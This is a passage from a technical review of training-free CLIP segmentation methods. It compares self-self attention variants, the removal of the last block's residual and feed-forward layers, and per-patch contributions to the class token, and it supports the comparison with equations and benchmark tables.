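| Query-query | 58.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| Key-key | 58.4 | 33.1 | 21.8 |
| Input tokens compared directly | 57.5 | 33.0 | 21.5 |
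| One random projection | 57.1 | 32.4 | 20.6 |
| Projection learned from 64 pictures | 60.4 | 34.7 | 22.6 |
| Query-key within a 3 by 3 window | 42.9 | 25.5 | 16.0 |
| Query-key weights from block 3 | 43.0 | 26.4 | 16.2 |
| Sharpened query-key | 21.7 | 9.5 | 4.1 |

A random projection matrix scores within two points of SCLIP on every benchmark. Random projections roughly preserve the relative distances between vectors, and the score is close to that of comparing the tokens directly. The tokens entering the last block must therefore already be more alike within an object than across objects, and CLIP's learned query and key matrices add little to that. Even the projection trained on each dataset gains only about a point on VOC21.

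The last three rows rule out some simpler explanations. Sharpening, which concentrates each patch's query-key attention on its highest-scoring patches, helps slightly on VOC21 and hurts on the other two benchmarks. So overly wide attention can't be the only problem, and the highest-scoring patches are often the wrong ones. Restricting attention to a small window performs about as well as MaskCLIP, which scores 43.4, 26.4 and 16.7 in the same study. On VOC21, self-self attention scores about 16 points higher than either. If that difference comes from the choice of patches, the benefit depends on attending to similar patches farther away, such as those at the other end of a bus.

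Borrowing attention from an earlier block gives worse results beyond block 5, with the weights from block 7 reaching only 21.9 on VOC21. Intermediate attention may still be useful when combined with the last block's. *ResCLIP* (2024) reports that intermediate attention contains class-specific localisation and uses it to reshape attention in the last block. Other work takes the affinity from separate vision models, an approach that *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) continues.

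### A preference for nearby patches

Hajimiri and colleagues object that SCLIP doesn't guarantee that each patch attends most to itself, as its design assumes. Its queries and keys can have different lengths, so other patches may attend more to a patch with an unusually long key than to themselves. Suppose patch $i$ has a key of length 1 and another patch has a key of length 3, and the cosine between the keys is 0.5. Patch $i$ then scores 1 with itself and 1.5 with the other patch. Hajimiri and colleagues also show that neighbouring patches on the same object can have very different attention maps.

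Their method, NACLIP (Neighbour-Aware CLIP), uses key-key attention with a bonus for nearby patches. If $g_i$ is the position of patch $i$ on the grid,

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{k_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert g_i - g_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma = 5.$$

The bonus is 1 for the patch itself, about 0.61 at a distance of five patches and 0.14 at ten. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, a bonus of 1 multiplies a weight by $e \approx 2.7$. This preference for nearby patches is mild, so a distant patch with a much more similar key can still receive more weight than a neighbour. $\sigma$ was chosen by counting how many patches would receive a sizeable bonus, without tuning on labelled images.

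Hajimiri and colleagues tested key-key attention and the neighbour bonus separately and together, keeping the rest of the last block unchanged. The average mIoU over eight benchmarks was 13.6 with query-key attention, 25.4 with key-key attention, 25.9 with the neighbour bonus and no similarity term, and 27.9 with key-key attention and the neighbour bonus combined. On COCO-Object, however, adding key-key similarity to the neighbour bonus lowered the score from 16.1 to 13.9.

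The neighbour-only result is surprising because its attention weights are nearly uniform and the same for every picture. On a 14 by 14 grid, only about 1% of each patch's attention goes to itself. Yet replacing query-key attention with this broad blur centred on each patch nearly doubles the average score. An improvement over the unmodified model in this set-up is therefore weak evidence that self-self attention has found patches of the same object, because much of the gain may come from removing the query-key weights. Wang and colleagues' local-window results suggest that similarity plays a larger role, and the two studies are hard to reconcile on this point.

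The complete NACLIP also drops the residual connection and the feed-forward layer from the last block. It averages 39.4 mIoU over the eight benchmarks, compared with 38.2 for SCLIP. Its advantage is larger on ViT-L/14, where, with mask refinement, NACLIP averages 47.2 over VOC21 and Context59 and SCLIP averages 36.4.

### GEM's normalisation and repeated averaging

Bousselham and colleagues built their Grounding Everything Module (GEM) on CLIP Surgery's parallel path, again without feed-forward layers, but start it four blocks before the end. They deal with unequal vector lengths directly, by scaling every projected vector to length 1. Each patch then always has its highest score with itself. Let $p_i$ be the normalised vector. The weights are

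$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(p_i^\top p_j/\tau\big), \qquad \tau = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\tfrac1N\sum_m \lVert x_m\rVert}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls as similarity decreases. Because it depends on the average length of the tokens before projection, it adapts to the image and the network without tuning on labelled data. Multiplying $\tau$ by other factors lowered the scores for ViT-B/16 on both datasets tested.

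GEM can also apply the averaging repeatedly to the vectors $p_i$ before applying it to the values. Each iteration replaces $p_i$ with $\sum_j a_{ij}p_j$, rescales the result to length 1 and recomputes the weights. GEM then uses the final weights to average the value vectors. It does this separately for queries, keys and values and adds the three outputs. Bousselham and colleagues divide the sum by two, while *VideoGEM* (Vogel, Bousselham and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to locating actions in video, divides it by three. The divisor changes the balance between the attention output and the residual connection, though it would not affect cosine similarity if the sum were used alone.

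The gains from these additions are modest. On VOC, value-value attention scores 41.9 mIoU in GEM's path. Normalisation with the adaptive temperature raises this to 44.4, and combining all three projections raises it to 45.1. One, two and three iterations then give 45.5, 46.2 and 45.6. On Pascal Context, the score peaks at 32.6 after one iteration and falls to 31.1 after three. Bousselham and colleagues say they fix the number of iterations at one, but their headline VOC score of 46.2 is their ablation result for two.

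GEM was also tested on OpenImages V7, where the labels cover nearly 6,000 classes. Annotators had marked individual points as inside or outside an object, and the test used only classes known to be in each picture. On these points, GEM had an IoU of 50.9, compared with 47.8 for CLIP Surgery, 42.0 for MaskCLIP and 27.6 for the unmodified map. The methods rank in the same order on the smaller benchmarks, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on a short list of common classes.

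### Whether this is clustering

Bousselham and colleagues argue that self-self attention works by clustering: patches that are already similar move towards a common average. The mathematics supports a version of this claim. Mean shift is a clustering method that repeatedly moves each point to a weighted average of the points around it, until the points gather at local peaks of density. With a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, the weight between two unit vectors is

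$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{2 - 2 z_i^\top z_j}{2\sigma^2}\right) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{z_i^\top z_j}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

After normalisation, this is exactly a softmax over dot products, with $\sigma^2$ as the temperature. *FLSL* (Su, Netchaev and colleagues, 2023) derives the correspondence for attention whose query, key and value projections are all the identity. GEM's iteration has the same form, except that it rescales the vectors to length 1 after each step.

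In a simulation, Bousselham and colleagues applied the iteration to 20 random five-dimensional vectors after a random linear projection. The vectors gathered into groups, and more iterations or a higher temperature produced fewer, larger ones. Mean shift predicts this, since a higher temperature means a wider kernel. But random vectors contain no objects, so the simulation shows that the procedure groups whatever it receives. CLIP's features determine whether the groups in a photograph correspond to objects such as a dog and a lawn. GEM also normally uses one iteration, while the clearest groups in the simulation appear after many.

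They also argue that self-self attention can pull similar patches together only if the projection is a contraction, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is below 1. A linear map's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two points. They measured average constants of 0.51 for the value projections, 0.63 for the keys and 0.66 for the queries.

Contraction alone doesn't imply grouping. Halving every vector halves all the distances, so no patch gets closer to its own object relative to the others. Without normalisation, halving the vectors would also flatten the softmax and mix unrelated patches more. GEM normalises its vectors immediately after projecting them, and its temperature depends only on the tokens before projection. Multiplying the query matrix by three would therefore raise the matrix's constant from 0.66 to 1.98 without changing any of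 GEM's attention weights.

Grouping can also occur when the projection does not contract distances. Suppose three unit vectors lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 20° and 90°, and the projection is the identity, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, a single averaging step moves them to about 7°, 13° and 90°, bringing the two similar vectors closer together and hardly moving the third. They group because the averaging weights increase with similarity. At a temperature of 1, the same step moves the vectors to about 20°, 25° and 54°, so the groups start to merge.

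Measurements on real images partly support the clustering account. Bousselham and colleagues compared how similar an object's patches are to each other with how similar they are to the background. The contrast between the two falls when GEM's path begins and usually recovers after three or four layers. The original path keeps a higher contrast until its last three layers, where the contrast drops sharply. Since GEM doesn't separate objects better at every layer, its advantage has more to do with the end of the network and with the match between patches and text, which improves steadily along GEM's path.

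### Removing the smallest attention weights

Self-self attention changes the scores but usually keeps the softmax, which gives every patch a positive weight. With hundreds of patches, many small weights can add up to a large share. Zohra and colleagues replaced the softmax with entmax, a transform that sets low weights to exactly zero:

$$a_j = \big[(\alpha - 1)s_j - \lambda\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

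Here $s_j$ is the attention score, $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the threshold $\lambda$ is chosen so that the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weights approach those of the softmax. At $\alpha = 2$, the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 give a threshold of 0.4 and weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The softmax would give about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. Zohra and colleagues mostly used $\alpha = 1.2$, which is closer to the softmax.

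The experiments changed only the attention in the last block and kept its residual connection and feed-forward layer. On VOC, with ViT-B/16 and 448-pixel images, entmax raises the score of query-query attention from 33.2 to 42.6 mIoU but lowers that of value-value attention from 45.3 to 42.5. The proposed explanation is that the gain depends on how much attention goes to patches outside the object's class. Value-value attention already concentrates on the right patches, so removing its small weights discards useful information. As evidence, entmax increased the share of attention that foreground patches give to other patches of the same class in every case except value-value attention on ViT-B/16. On ViT-L/14, where value-value attention is more diffuse, entmax raises its VOC score from 24.6 to 30.9.

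A control experiment suggests that it matters which weights are removed. For query-key attention at 224 pixels, removing the same number of weights at random left the VOC score at 13.4, while sharpening the softmax gave 19.4 and entmax gave 21.8. However, value-value attention with an ordinary softmax gives the best ViT-B/16 scores on VOC, Pascal Context and ADE20K. Sparsity mainly brings the other projections closer to those scores.

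In their results, self-self attention isn't always better than no attention. On VOC with ViT-B/16, the value-only readout beats query-query and key-key attention with a softmax, but not value-value attention. On ViT-L/14, query-query and key-key attention score 6.1 and 5.0, below the unmodified model's 6.5.

### Why studies rank the projections differently

Bousselham and colleagues found key-key and query-query attention slightly better than value-value attention. Zohra and colleagues found value-value attention far ahead. The comparison is fairly direct because they followed GEM's evaluation procedure, with the same picture size and prompt, although they chose the best background threshold for VOC and GEM uses a fixed one. These are the VOC scores for ViT-B/16:

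| Attention | Bousselham and colleagues, softmax | Bousselham and colleagues, normalised | Zohra and colleagues, softmax | Zohra and colleagues, entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-query | 43.8 | 44.7 | 33.2 | 42.6 |
| Key-key | 43.9 | 44.8 | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| Value-value | 41.9 | 44.4 | 45.3 | 42.5 |
| All three combined | 43.1 | 45.1 | 40.3 | 42.6 |

The projections' scores differ by two points in GEM's path and by 24 in the last block alone. The most likely reason is the residual connection. In the set-up of Zohra and colleagues, a single attention output is added to the whole residual input of the last block, which can outweigh it. GEM starts from an earlier residual input and adds the attention outputs of several blocks to it, so a weak output in one block matters less. Lan and colleagues found that, across different kinds of attention in the last block, mIoU tends to rise with the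 size of the attention output.

The size of that output depends on how closely the averaged values align. Two unit vectors pointing the same way have an average of length 1, two at right angles have an average of length 0.71, and two opposite ones cancel out. Value-value attention gives the most weight to values that point in similar directions, so it should preserve their length best. Query-query and key-key attention may give weight to patches whose values are less aligned. Their output would then be smaller and have less effect when added to a large residual, even if the patches are sensible ones.

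In GEM's ablation, starting the path four blocks before the end gives 45.5 mIoU on VOC, and starting it two blocks before the end gives 43.8. With only the last block, the score drops to 4.8, or to 26.2 if the feed-forward layer is kept. A ranking of projections from the longer path therefore may not hold when only the last block is used.

The same mechanism may partly explain another large difference in scores. SCLIP sums query-query and key-key attention and scores 58.9 on VOC21 with 448-pixel images. Zohra and colleagues average the two, which halves the attention output, and get 27.7. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because results for key-key attention alone also differ. Wang and colleagues report 58.4 on VOC21, while Hajimiri and colleagues report 36.0. Both use the same image size and windows and, by their descriptions, the same last block.

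## The residual connection and feed-forward layer in the last block

For each patch, the last block adds the attention output to the patch's own input, which the residual connection carries past the attention step. Self-self attention changes only the attention output. In ClearCLIP, Lan and colleagues tested whether the map should include the patch's input.

### Reading the two parts separately

Before the feed-forward layer, the last block's output for patch $i$ is

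$$y_i = x_i + o_i, \qquad o_i = W_o \sum_j a_{ij} v_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the residual and $o_i$ the attention output. Lan and colleagues compared each part with the text embeddings on its own. On COCO-Stuff, using ViT-B/16 and its ordinary query-key attention, the attention output scores 11.6 mIoU, the residual 0.01 and their sum 4.4.

A score of 0.01 is well below random guessing and would make sense if nearly every patch in the dataset got the same label. A method that always predicts one class scores that class's share of the pixels divided by 171, so a class covering 1.7% of the pixels would give 0.01.

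The sum does worse than the attention output because the longer vector has more influence on the cosine. Leaving out the final normalisation and projection,

$$\cos(x_i + o_i,\, t) = \frac{\lVert x_i\rVert \cos(x_i, t) + \lVert o_i\rVert \cos(o_i, t)}{\lVert x_i + o_i\rVert}.$$

Liu and colleagues saw a similar loss on COCO, where adding the residual to the attention output cut accuracy at naming boxed objects from 35.7% to 15.1%.

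The near-zero score suggests that CLIP's final projection can't match the residual's information with text. Lan and colleagues go further than this evidence supports when they conclude that residual features contain less local information. The block computes its queries, keys and values from $x_i$, so any local information in a patch's value was already in the token that entered the block. SCLIP's good results from comparing the input tokens directly also suggest that those tokens contain local information. The value and output matrices apparently convert some of it into a form that the projection can use.

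### Large values in a few channels

Lan and colleagues attribute the residual's poor map to a few of the 768 channels (the numbers in a token's vector), which have far larger values than the rest. If most patches share these large values, their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

Suppose a vector has three channels, one that is large everywhere, one for dogs and one for grass. A dog patch has the residual $(20, 1, 0)$ and a grass patch has $(20, 0, 1)$. Their cosine similarity is $400/401$, or 0.998, although without the first channel it would be 0. Let the text vector for "dog" be $(0, 1, 0)$ and the one for "grass" be $(0.1, 0, 0.995)$. Both text vectors have length 1, so each patch gets the label with the larger dot product. The dog patch scores 1 with "dog" and 2 with "grass", and the grass patch scores 0 and about 3, so both patches are labelled "grass".

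The wrong label depends on the small 0.1 in the "grass" text embedding. If both text embeddings had the same value in the first channel, that channel would add the same amount to both scores and couldn't change which is larger. Dominant channels therefore harm segmentation only to the extent that the class text embeddings differ in them.

To measure this dominance, Lan and colleagues took all the numbers in a layer's feature map, applied a softmax to them and computed the normalised entropy of the result:

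$$H = -\frac{1}{\log(nd)}\sum_{i,c} p_{ic}\log p_{ic}, \qquad p_{ic} = \frac{e^{X_{ic}}}{\sum_{m,k} e^{X_{mk}}}.$$

Here $X_{ic}$ is the value of channel $c$ at patch $i$, $n$ is the number of patches and $d$ the number of channels. The entropy is 1 if all values are equal and close to 0 if a few dominate. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the attention output stays near 1 at every layer, while the residual and the sum fall to nearly 0 from the middle layers on. Their largest values also grow with depth and are almost 90 times as large in the last layer as in early layers. In DINO, the vision model trained without text, the entropies hardly change and the largest values usually stay below 10.

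A value of this entropy near 0 means that a few individual entries are much larger than even the others in their channel, which could happen if a few patches are extreme. It doesn't show that the patches share a dominant channel. If one channel had the same very large value at all 196 patches of a 14 by 14 grid, the entropy would be $\ln 196/\ln(196 \times 768)$, or about 0.44. Averaging each channel of the residual gives better evidence for shared channels, and a few channels again dominate there.

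Lan and colleagues suggest that image-text training causes the imbalance by favouring global features. The comparison with DINO supports this only weakly because the two models differ in their data as well as their objective. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also found extreme values in some patch tokens of DINOv2, DINO's successor, which likewise learns without captions. Extreme values can therefore arise without training on text, though such training may still matter for channels that are large across most patches.

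A more direct test is to remove the largest residual channels and keep the rest. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the score is 22.1 mIoU with the whole residual, 30.2 without the top 5% of its channels, 33.5 without the top 10%, 37.4 without the top 30%, and 38.1 with no residual at all. The top 5%, about 38 channels, accounts for only half of the damage, and the rest is spread over a couple of hundred more. Normalising the residual, which makes it much smaller, also gives 38.1, so a small residual does no harm but doesn't seem to help either.

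*Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Yan and Kang, 2025) traces the largest channel to the feed-forward layers of the later blocks, where the weights producing that channel are much larger than those for any other. The residual connection then carries the channel's large values forward. The paper's fix rescales the oversized weights to the average size of the others from block 7 onwards, and uses the rescaled weights only to compute the value vectors. Applied to ClearCLIP, this raises the average over five benchmarks from 37.5 to 38.0, but starting at block 5 or 6 lowers it to about 37. The small gain suggests that the channel does most of its harm through the last residual, which ClearCLIP has already removed.

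### Scaling the attention output and removing the residual

If the residual drowns out the attention output, making the attention output larger should help. Lan and colleagues tested this with

$$y_i = x_i + \alpha\, o_i,$$

for values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 100. The score rises with $\alpha$ for every type of attention they tried, and drops sharply when $\alpha$ is below 1. Since cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, a very large $\alpha$ gives almost the same map as using $o_i$ alone.

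If the dog patch in the three-channel example has an attention output of $(0, 0.8, 0)$, then with $\alpha = 1$ it scores 1.8 with "dog" and 2 with "grass", so it is still mislabelled. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 increases its "dog" score to 2.6, which corrects the label.

ClearCLIP drops the residual connection and the feed-forward layer in the last block, and uses query-query attention. The table shows the mIoU for each combination, with ViT-B/16 and query-query attention throughout.

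| Residual | Feed-forward layer | VOC20 | Context59 | COCO-Stuff | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 68.4 | 24.9 | 14.7 | 20.8 | 7.6 | 27.3 |
| kept | removed | 62.8 | 25.5 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 6.9 | 25.9 |
| removed | kept | 77.6 | 31.8 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 14.7 | 33.7 |
| removed | removed | 80.9 | 35.9 | 23.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 37.5 |

The choice of attention still matters. The unmodified model averages 12.6 on these benchmarks. Removing the residual connection and feed-forward layer but keeping query-key attention raises the average to 27.6. Switching to query-query attention but keeping both parts gives almost the same result. Each change alone adds about 15 points, and together they add 25.

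The same edit works on models trained on other data. At the Base size, it raises the five-benchmark average from 13.8 to 37.9 for OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and from 11.0 to 36.4 for MetaCLIP, which uses a different collection of image-text pairs.

SCLIP's doubled attention output roughly corresponds to $\alpha = 2$. With the residual and feed-forward layer, SCLIP averages 35.2 in Lan and colleagues' reproduction, about eight points more than query-query attention. Without them, SCLIP's attention averages about 37.0 and query-query attention 37.5. SCLIP's advantage over query-query attention therefore disappears without the residual, as we would expect if it came from the doubled output.

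In SCLIP's own ablations, query-query attention alone scored 21.7 on COCO-Stuff, close to the full method's 22.4. This conflicts with the 14.7 that Lan and colleagues measured with the whole block in place. The two studies would agree if SCLIP's single-projection runs had also doubled the attention output.

### Why the larger model fails

In Lan and colleagues' experiments on ViT-L/14, query-query and key-key attention do worse than ordinary query-key attention if the rest of the block stays the same. The same happens in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. In Zohra and colleagues' results for CLIP's ViT-L/14, key-key attention scores below query-key attention on all three of their datasets, but query-query attention does so only on VOC. Lan and colleagues attribute the failure to the residual, whose norm in the last block is much larger in ViT-L/14 than in ViT-B/16. Better attention weights make little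 difference if the attention output is a small part of the sum. If the first channel in the three-channel example were 60 instead of 20, $\alpha$ would have to exceed 6.25 for the dog patch to be labelled "dog", and SCLIP's doubling would no longer be enough.

Removing the residual helps the larger model more, as this account predicts. The scores below are averages over the five benchmarks without a background class. "Edited" means that Lan and colleagues removed the residual and the feed-forward layer but kept each method's own attention. The exception is the unmodified model, which they also switched to query-query attention, producing ClearCLIP.

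| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16, edited | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 12.6 | 37.5 | 5.4 | 34.5 |
| SCLIP | 35.2 | 37.0 | 23.6 | 34.7 |

The edit adds about two points to SCLIP on the smaller model and eleven on the larger one. Within ViT-B/16, value-value attention and the value-only readout also gain less from it than other kinds of attention, because their attention outputs have larger norms and so the residual had less influence on their maps.

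ViT-L/14 remains three points behind ViT-B/16 after the edit, even though it is the better image classifier, so something other than the last residual must also contribute. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, 2025) measures how well the cosine similarity of two patches predicts whether they belong to the same class. The similarity becomes more predictive through the early layers and less predictive towards the end. Excluding the final layer, the sharp fall covers the last two layers of ViT-B/16 but the last seven of ViT-L/14. The larger model's tokens are therefore already harder to tell apart when they reach the block that ClearCLIP changes.

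*VIP* (2026) notes that most training-free methods that use CLIP alone still do better with the Base model, and also attributes this to depth. SC-CLIP is one exception. In a comparison in *Direct Segmentation without Logits Optimization for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), its average over eight benchmarks rises from 43.9 with ViT-B/16 to 45.2 with ViT-L/14, while ClearCLIP's falls from 38.1 to 36.5.

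### Whether the feed-forward layer does harm

In CLIP Surgery, Li and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers push features towards the wrong classes. In their ablation on Pascal Context, a parallel path that collects only feed-forward outputs has an mSC of −4.3, so its maps are slightly inverted. But adding feed-forward outputs to the attention outputs lowers the score by only two points, so they do little damage when the attention outputs are present.

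In ClearCLIP's ablation, removing the feed-forward layer lowers the average score by 1.4 points if the residual connection is kept, with nearly all of the loss on VOC20, but raises it by 3.8 points if the residual has already been removed. GEM's ablation shows a larger drop, in which the path through only the last block lost most of its VOC score without the feed-forward layer.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer's output becomes unreliable once the residual is gone, because the layer then receives $o_i$ alone instead of the normalised sum $x_i + o_i$, and this input is unlike anything it processed in training. On this view the layer isn't harmful in itself, and removing it mostly repairs a side effect of removing the residual. This fits the ClearCLIP and GEM results. The small loss in CLIP Surgery doesn't contradict it, because that path combines the outputs of several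 blocks in a way that CLIP never did in training. The evidence against the residual is much stronger, since removing it helps on all five benchmarks whether or not the feed-forward layer stays.

### Later methods that keep or strengthen the residual

Dropping both parts of the last block has become common practice. *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) does so too, but argues that methods should also correct the blocks before it. In those blocks, a stronger residual can help. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu change the attention step of selected late blocks to

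$$\hat{X}^{l} = (1+\alpha)\,X^{l-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(X^{l-1})\big),$$

where $X^{l-1}$ contains the tokens entering block $l$ and $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the complete attention step. They reweight the feed-forward step in the same way. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the residual's weight relative to the attention output rises by 22%. They apply this to blocks 10 and 11 of ViT-B/16 and to blocks 17 to 23 of ViT-L/14, and still remove the residual and feed-forward layer from the last block.

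The two treatments of the residual are compatible because the last block's output has to match text, which the residual does badly, while an earlier block's output only has to supply good queries, keys and values to the next block. A stronger residual in the earlier blocks preserves more of the differences between patches that the middle layers established. However, it raises the average over four benchmarks with ViT-B/16 only from 27.5 to 28.1, and the average drops to 27.7 if block 9 is included or if $\alpha$ is 0.2. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu also chose these settings using 1,000 annotated training pictures from three of the benchmark datasets, so the gain may partly reflect the tuning.

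Fine-tuning can change which readout works best. CLIPSelf is CLIP further trained to match the features of image regions to embeddings of the corresponding crops. *ATAS* (2025) reports that ClearCLIP's original readout gives lower mIoU with CLIPSelf than with OpenAI's CLIP on every dataset tested. A likely reason is that the extra training constrains the patch outputs, so a readout that discards part of the last block loses some of what that training improved.

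Li, Lu and colleagues leave CLIP's last block unchanged and adjust the patch scores afterwards. In their set-up, the unmodified map scores 18.6 on VOC21 and 7.2 on COCO-Stuff. Labelling patches by how each class's map differs from a uniform one raises these scores to 44.2 and 12.1 without using another model. This may help because it reduces the constant amount that a dominant channel adds to one class's score at every patch, like the 2 points for "grass" in the three-channel example. The full method also filters out low-confidence patches, sharpens the enlarged maps and takes its affinity from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It reaches 67.8 and 28.9, higher than ClearCLIP on both benchmarks. The residual therefore obscures the class information in the unmodified map without destroying it, although much of the improvement on COCO-Stuff comes from Stable Diffusion.

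## What each patch contributes to the image-level score

MaskCLIP, ClearCLIP and the methods between them treat each patch's vector as if it were the class token and find which text it matches. A patch affects CLIP's image-level score only through what it adds to the actual class token, which these methods don't measure. Schaffer and colleagues, who prove that correct classification doesn't determine the patch scores, draw a similar distinction between token decoding, which maps each token into the model's output space, and attribution, which traces a prediction back to the patches.

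A patch's contribution is its value multiplied by the attention weight that the class token gives it. A patch whose value matches a text well can therefore add little to the image's score for that text if its weight is small. Suppose a picture has three patches, showing a dog's head, its tail and some grass, and that the text "dog" is embedded at $(1, 0)$ and "grass" at $(0, 1)$.

| Patch | Value after the output layer | Attention weight | Contribution |
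|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.69 | (0.621, 0.069) |
| Tail | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.01 | (0.0095, 0.0005) |
| Grass | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.30 | (0.060, 0.240) |

The tail's value has the highest cosine with "dog", so the tail ranks first in a map of the values. But the class token gives the tail very little attention, so the tail supplies only 1.4% of the total "dog" score of 0.69, compared with about 9% from the grass.

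### Splitting the image vector

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, apply this accounting to the whole image encoder. Each block adds an attention output and a feed-forward output to the class token, so the final class token is the sum of everything the blocks have added:

$$z_0 = e + \sum_{b}\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{n} a_{0i}^{b,h}\, W_o^{b,h} v_i^{b,h} + \sum_b m^b.$$

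Here $e$ is the class token as it enters the first block, $m^b$ is what the feed-forward layer of block $b$ adds to the class token, and $a_{0i}^{b,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$ in head $h$ of block $b$.

The final layer normalisation isn't linear, so it seems to prevent us from carrying the sum through to the image vector. However, once the encoder has processed a picture, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the class token's entries are just two known numbers. With learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$,

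$$\mathrm{LN}(z_0) = \frac{\gamma}{s}\odot z_0 + \Big(\beta - \frac{\mu\gamma}{s}\Big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With $\mu$ and $s$ held fixed, the scaling acts on each term separately, and the contribution of token $i$ through one head is

$$c_i^{b,h} = W_{\text{proj}}\Big(\frac{\gamma}{s}\odot a_{0i}^{b,h}\, W_o^{b,h} v_i^{b,h}\Big).$$

Gandelsman and colleagues divide the constant in the second bracket equally among these terms. Every patch then receives the same amount, so the pattern of a heat map for one text doesn't change. For a text vector $t$ of length 1, the image-level score is

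$$\cos\big(f(I), t\big) = \frac{1}{\lVert f(I)\rVert}\Big(\sum_{b,h,i} c_i^{b,h}\cdot t + \text{terms from } e \text{ and } m^b\Big).$$

The dot products add up to the image-level score, unlike the cosines in a patch-text map. Summing the dot products over blocks and heads gives one number per patch, and these numbers form a heat map. Summing over patches instead gives one number per head.

The sum is exact for a completed forward pass, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a patch. Removal would change $\mu$, $s$, the attention weights and every later token that depended on the patch. By the late blocks, each token also contains information from elsewhere in the image, so a position's contribution may not come only from the pixels there. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse only direct effects.

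### Which blocks and heads matter

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms carry information about a particular picture by replacing terms with their averages over ImageNet's validation set and measuring the zero-shot classification accuracy of OpenCLIP models. Replacing the direct contributions of all feed-forward layers lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% for ViT-B/16 and from 75.3% to 74.1% for ViT-L/14. Replacing what the class token contributes by attending to itself lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by less than one point. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a large direct effect. Nearly all the information needed for this task therefore reaches the image vector from the patches through those four layers. The feed-forward layers still matter indirectly, because they shape the tokens that later attention layers take as input.

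The contributions lie in the space that images and texts share, so text can also describe what each head adds. The TextSpan algorithm starts with 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it picks the description whose dot product with the head's output varies most across images, removes that direction from the data, and repeats. ViT-L/14 still reaches 72.8% accuracy when each head keeps only the directions of its 60 chosen descriptions and every term outside the last four attention layers is replaced by its average.

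Some heads specialise, while many others have no clear role. In ViT-L/14, one head's top descriptions are shapes ("A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle"), and other heads' are colours, textures, letters or numbers of objects. Several heads specialise in location, in the sense of the kind of place or the part of the world rather than the position of something in the picture. One has "Urban subway station" and "Cozy home interior" among its top descriptions, and another has "Photo captured in the Arizona desert". In a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the patches on the tower contribute most to one head's "Photo taken in Paris, France" direction.

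Gandelsman and colleagues used the location heads to test whether backgrounds influence CLIP's decisions. The Waterbirds dataset places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, and models often misclassify a waterbird shown on land. Averaging out the location heads raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Averaging out ten random heads instead raised it to 57.7% in the best of five trials, so about ten points of the gain may not depend on which heads they chose. For ViT-B/16, accuracy was 45.6% with all heads intact, 57.5% without the location heads and 52.3% without random heads. In such pictures, part of the class score comes from the background, and an accurate map of contributions should show that part on the background patches.

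The contributions also localise single objects fairly well. On ImageNet-Segmentation, where each map has to separate one object from its background, the summed contributions reached 54.5 mIoU, compared with 47.5 for the best earlier attribution method tested. Gandelsman and colleagues obtained the 54.5 after subtracting the average map over all ImageNet class names from each map.

### TraceCLIP's tests on COCO

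TraceCLIP uses the contributions from a single block as patch features. Liu and colleagues sum $W_{\text{proj}}\,a_{0i}^{h} W_o^{h} v_i^{h}$ over the heads, and their formula omits the final normalisation. They compared these features with other readouts on annotated COCO objects. Region accuracy is the percentage of objects for which the average feature inside the object's box matches the correct class name better than any other. The table reports it alongside pointing accuracy, which is based only on the best-matching patch.

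| Readout from the last block | Region, ViT-B/16 | Pointing, ViT-B/16 | Region, ViT-L/14 | Pointing, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block input | 5.2 | 15.7 | 0.9 | 12.2 |
| Value vector | 8.4 | 21.8 | 7.4 | 26.4 |
| Attention output | 35.7 | 48.9 | 37.9 | 55.5 |
| Attention output plus residual | 15.1 | 19.2 | 9.9 | 13.8 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.4 | 26.2 | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Final patch output | 11.3 | 19.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
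| Contribution to the class token | 43.1 | 65.7 | 47.1 | 68.9 |

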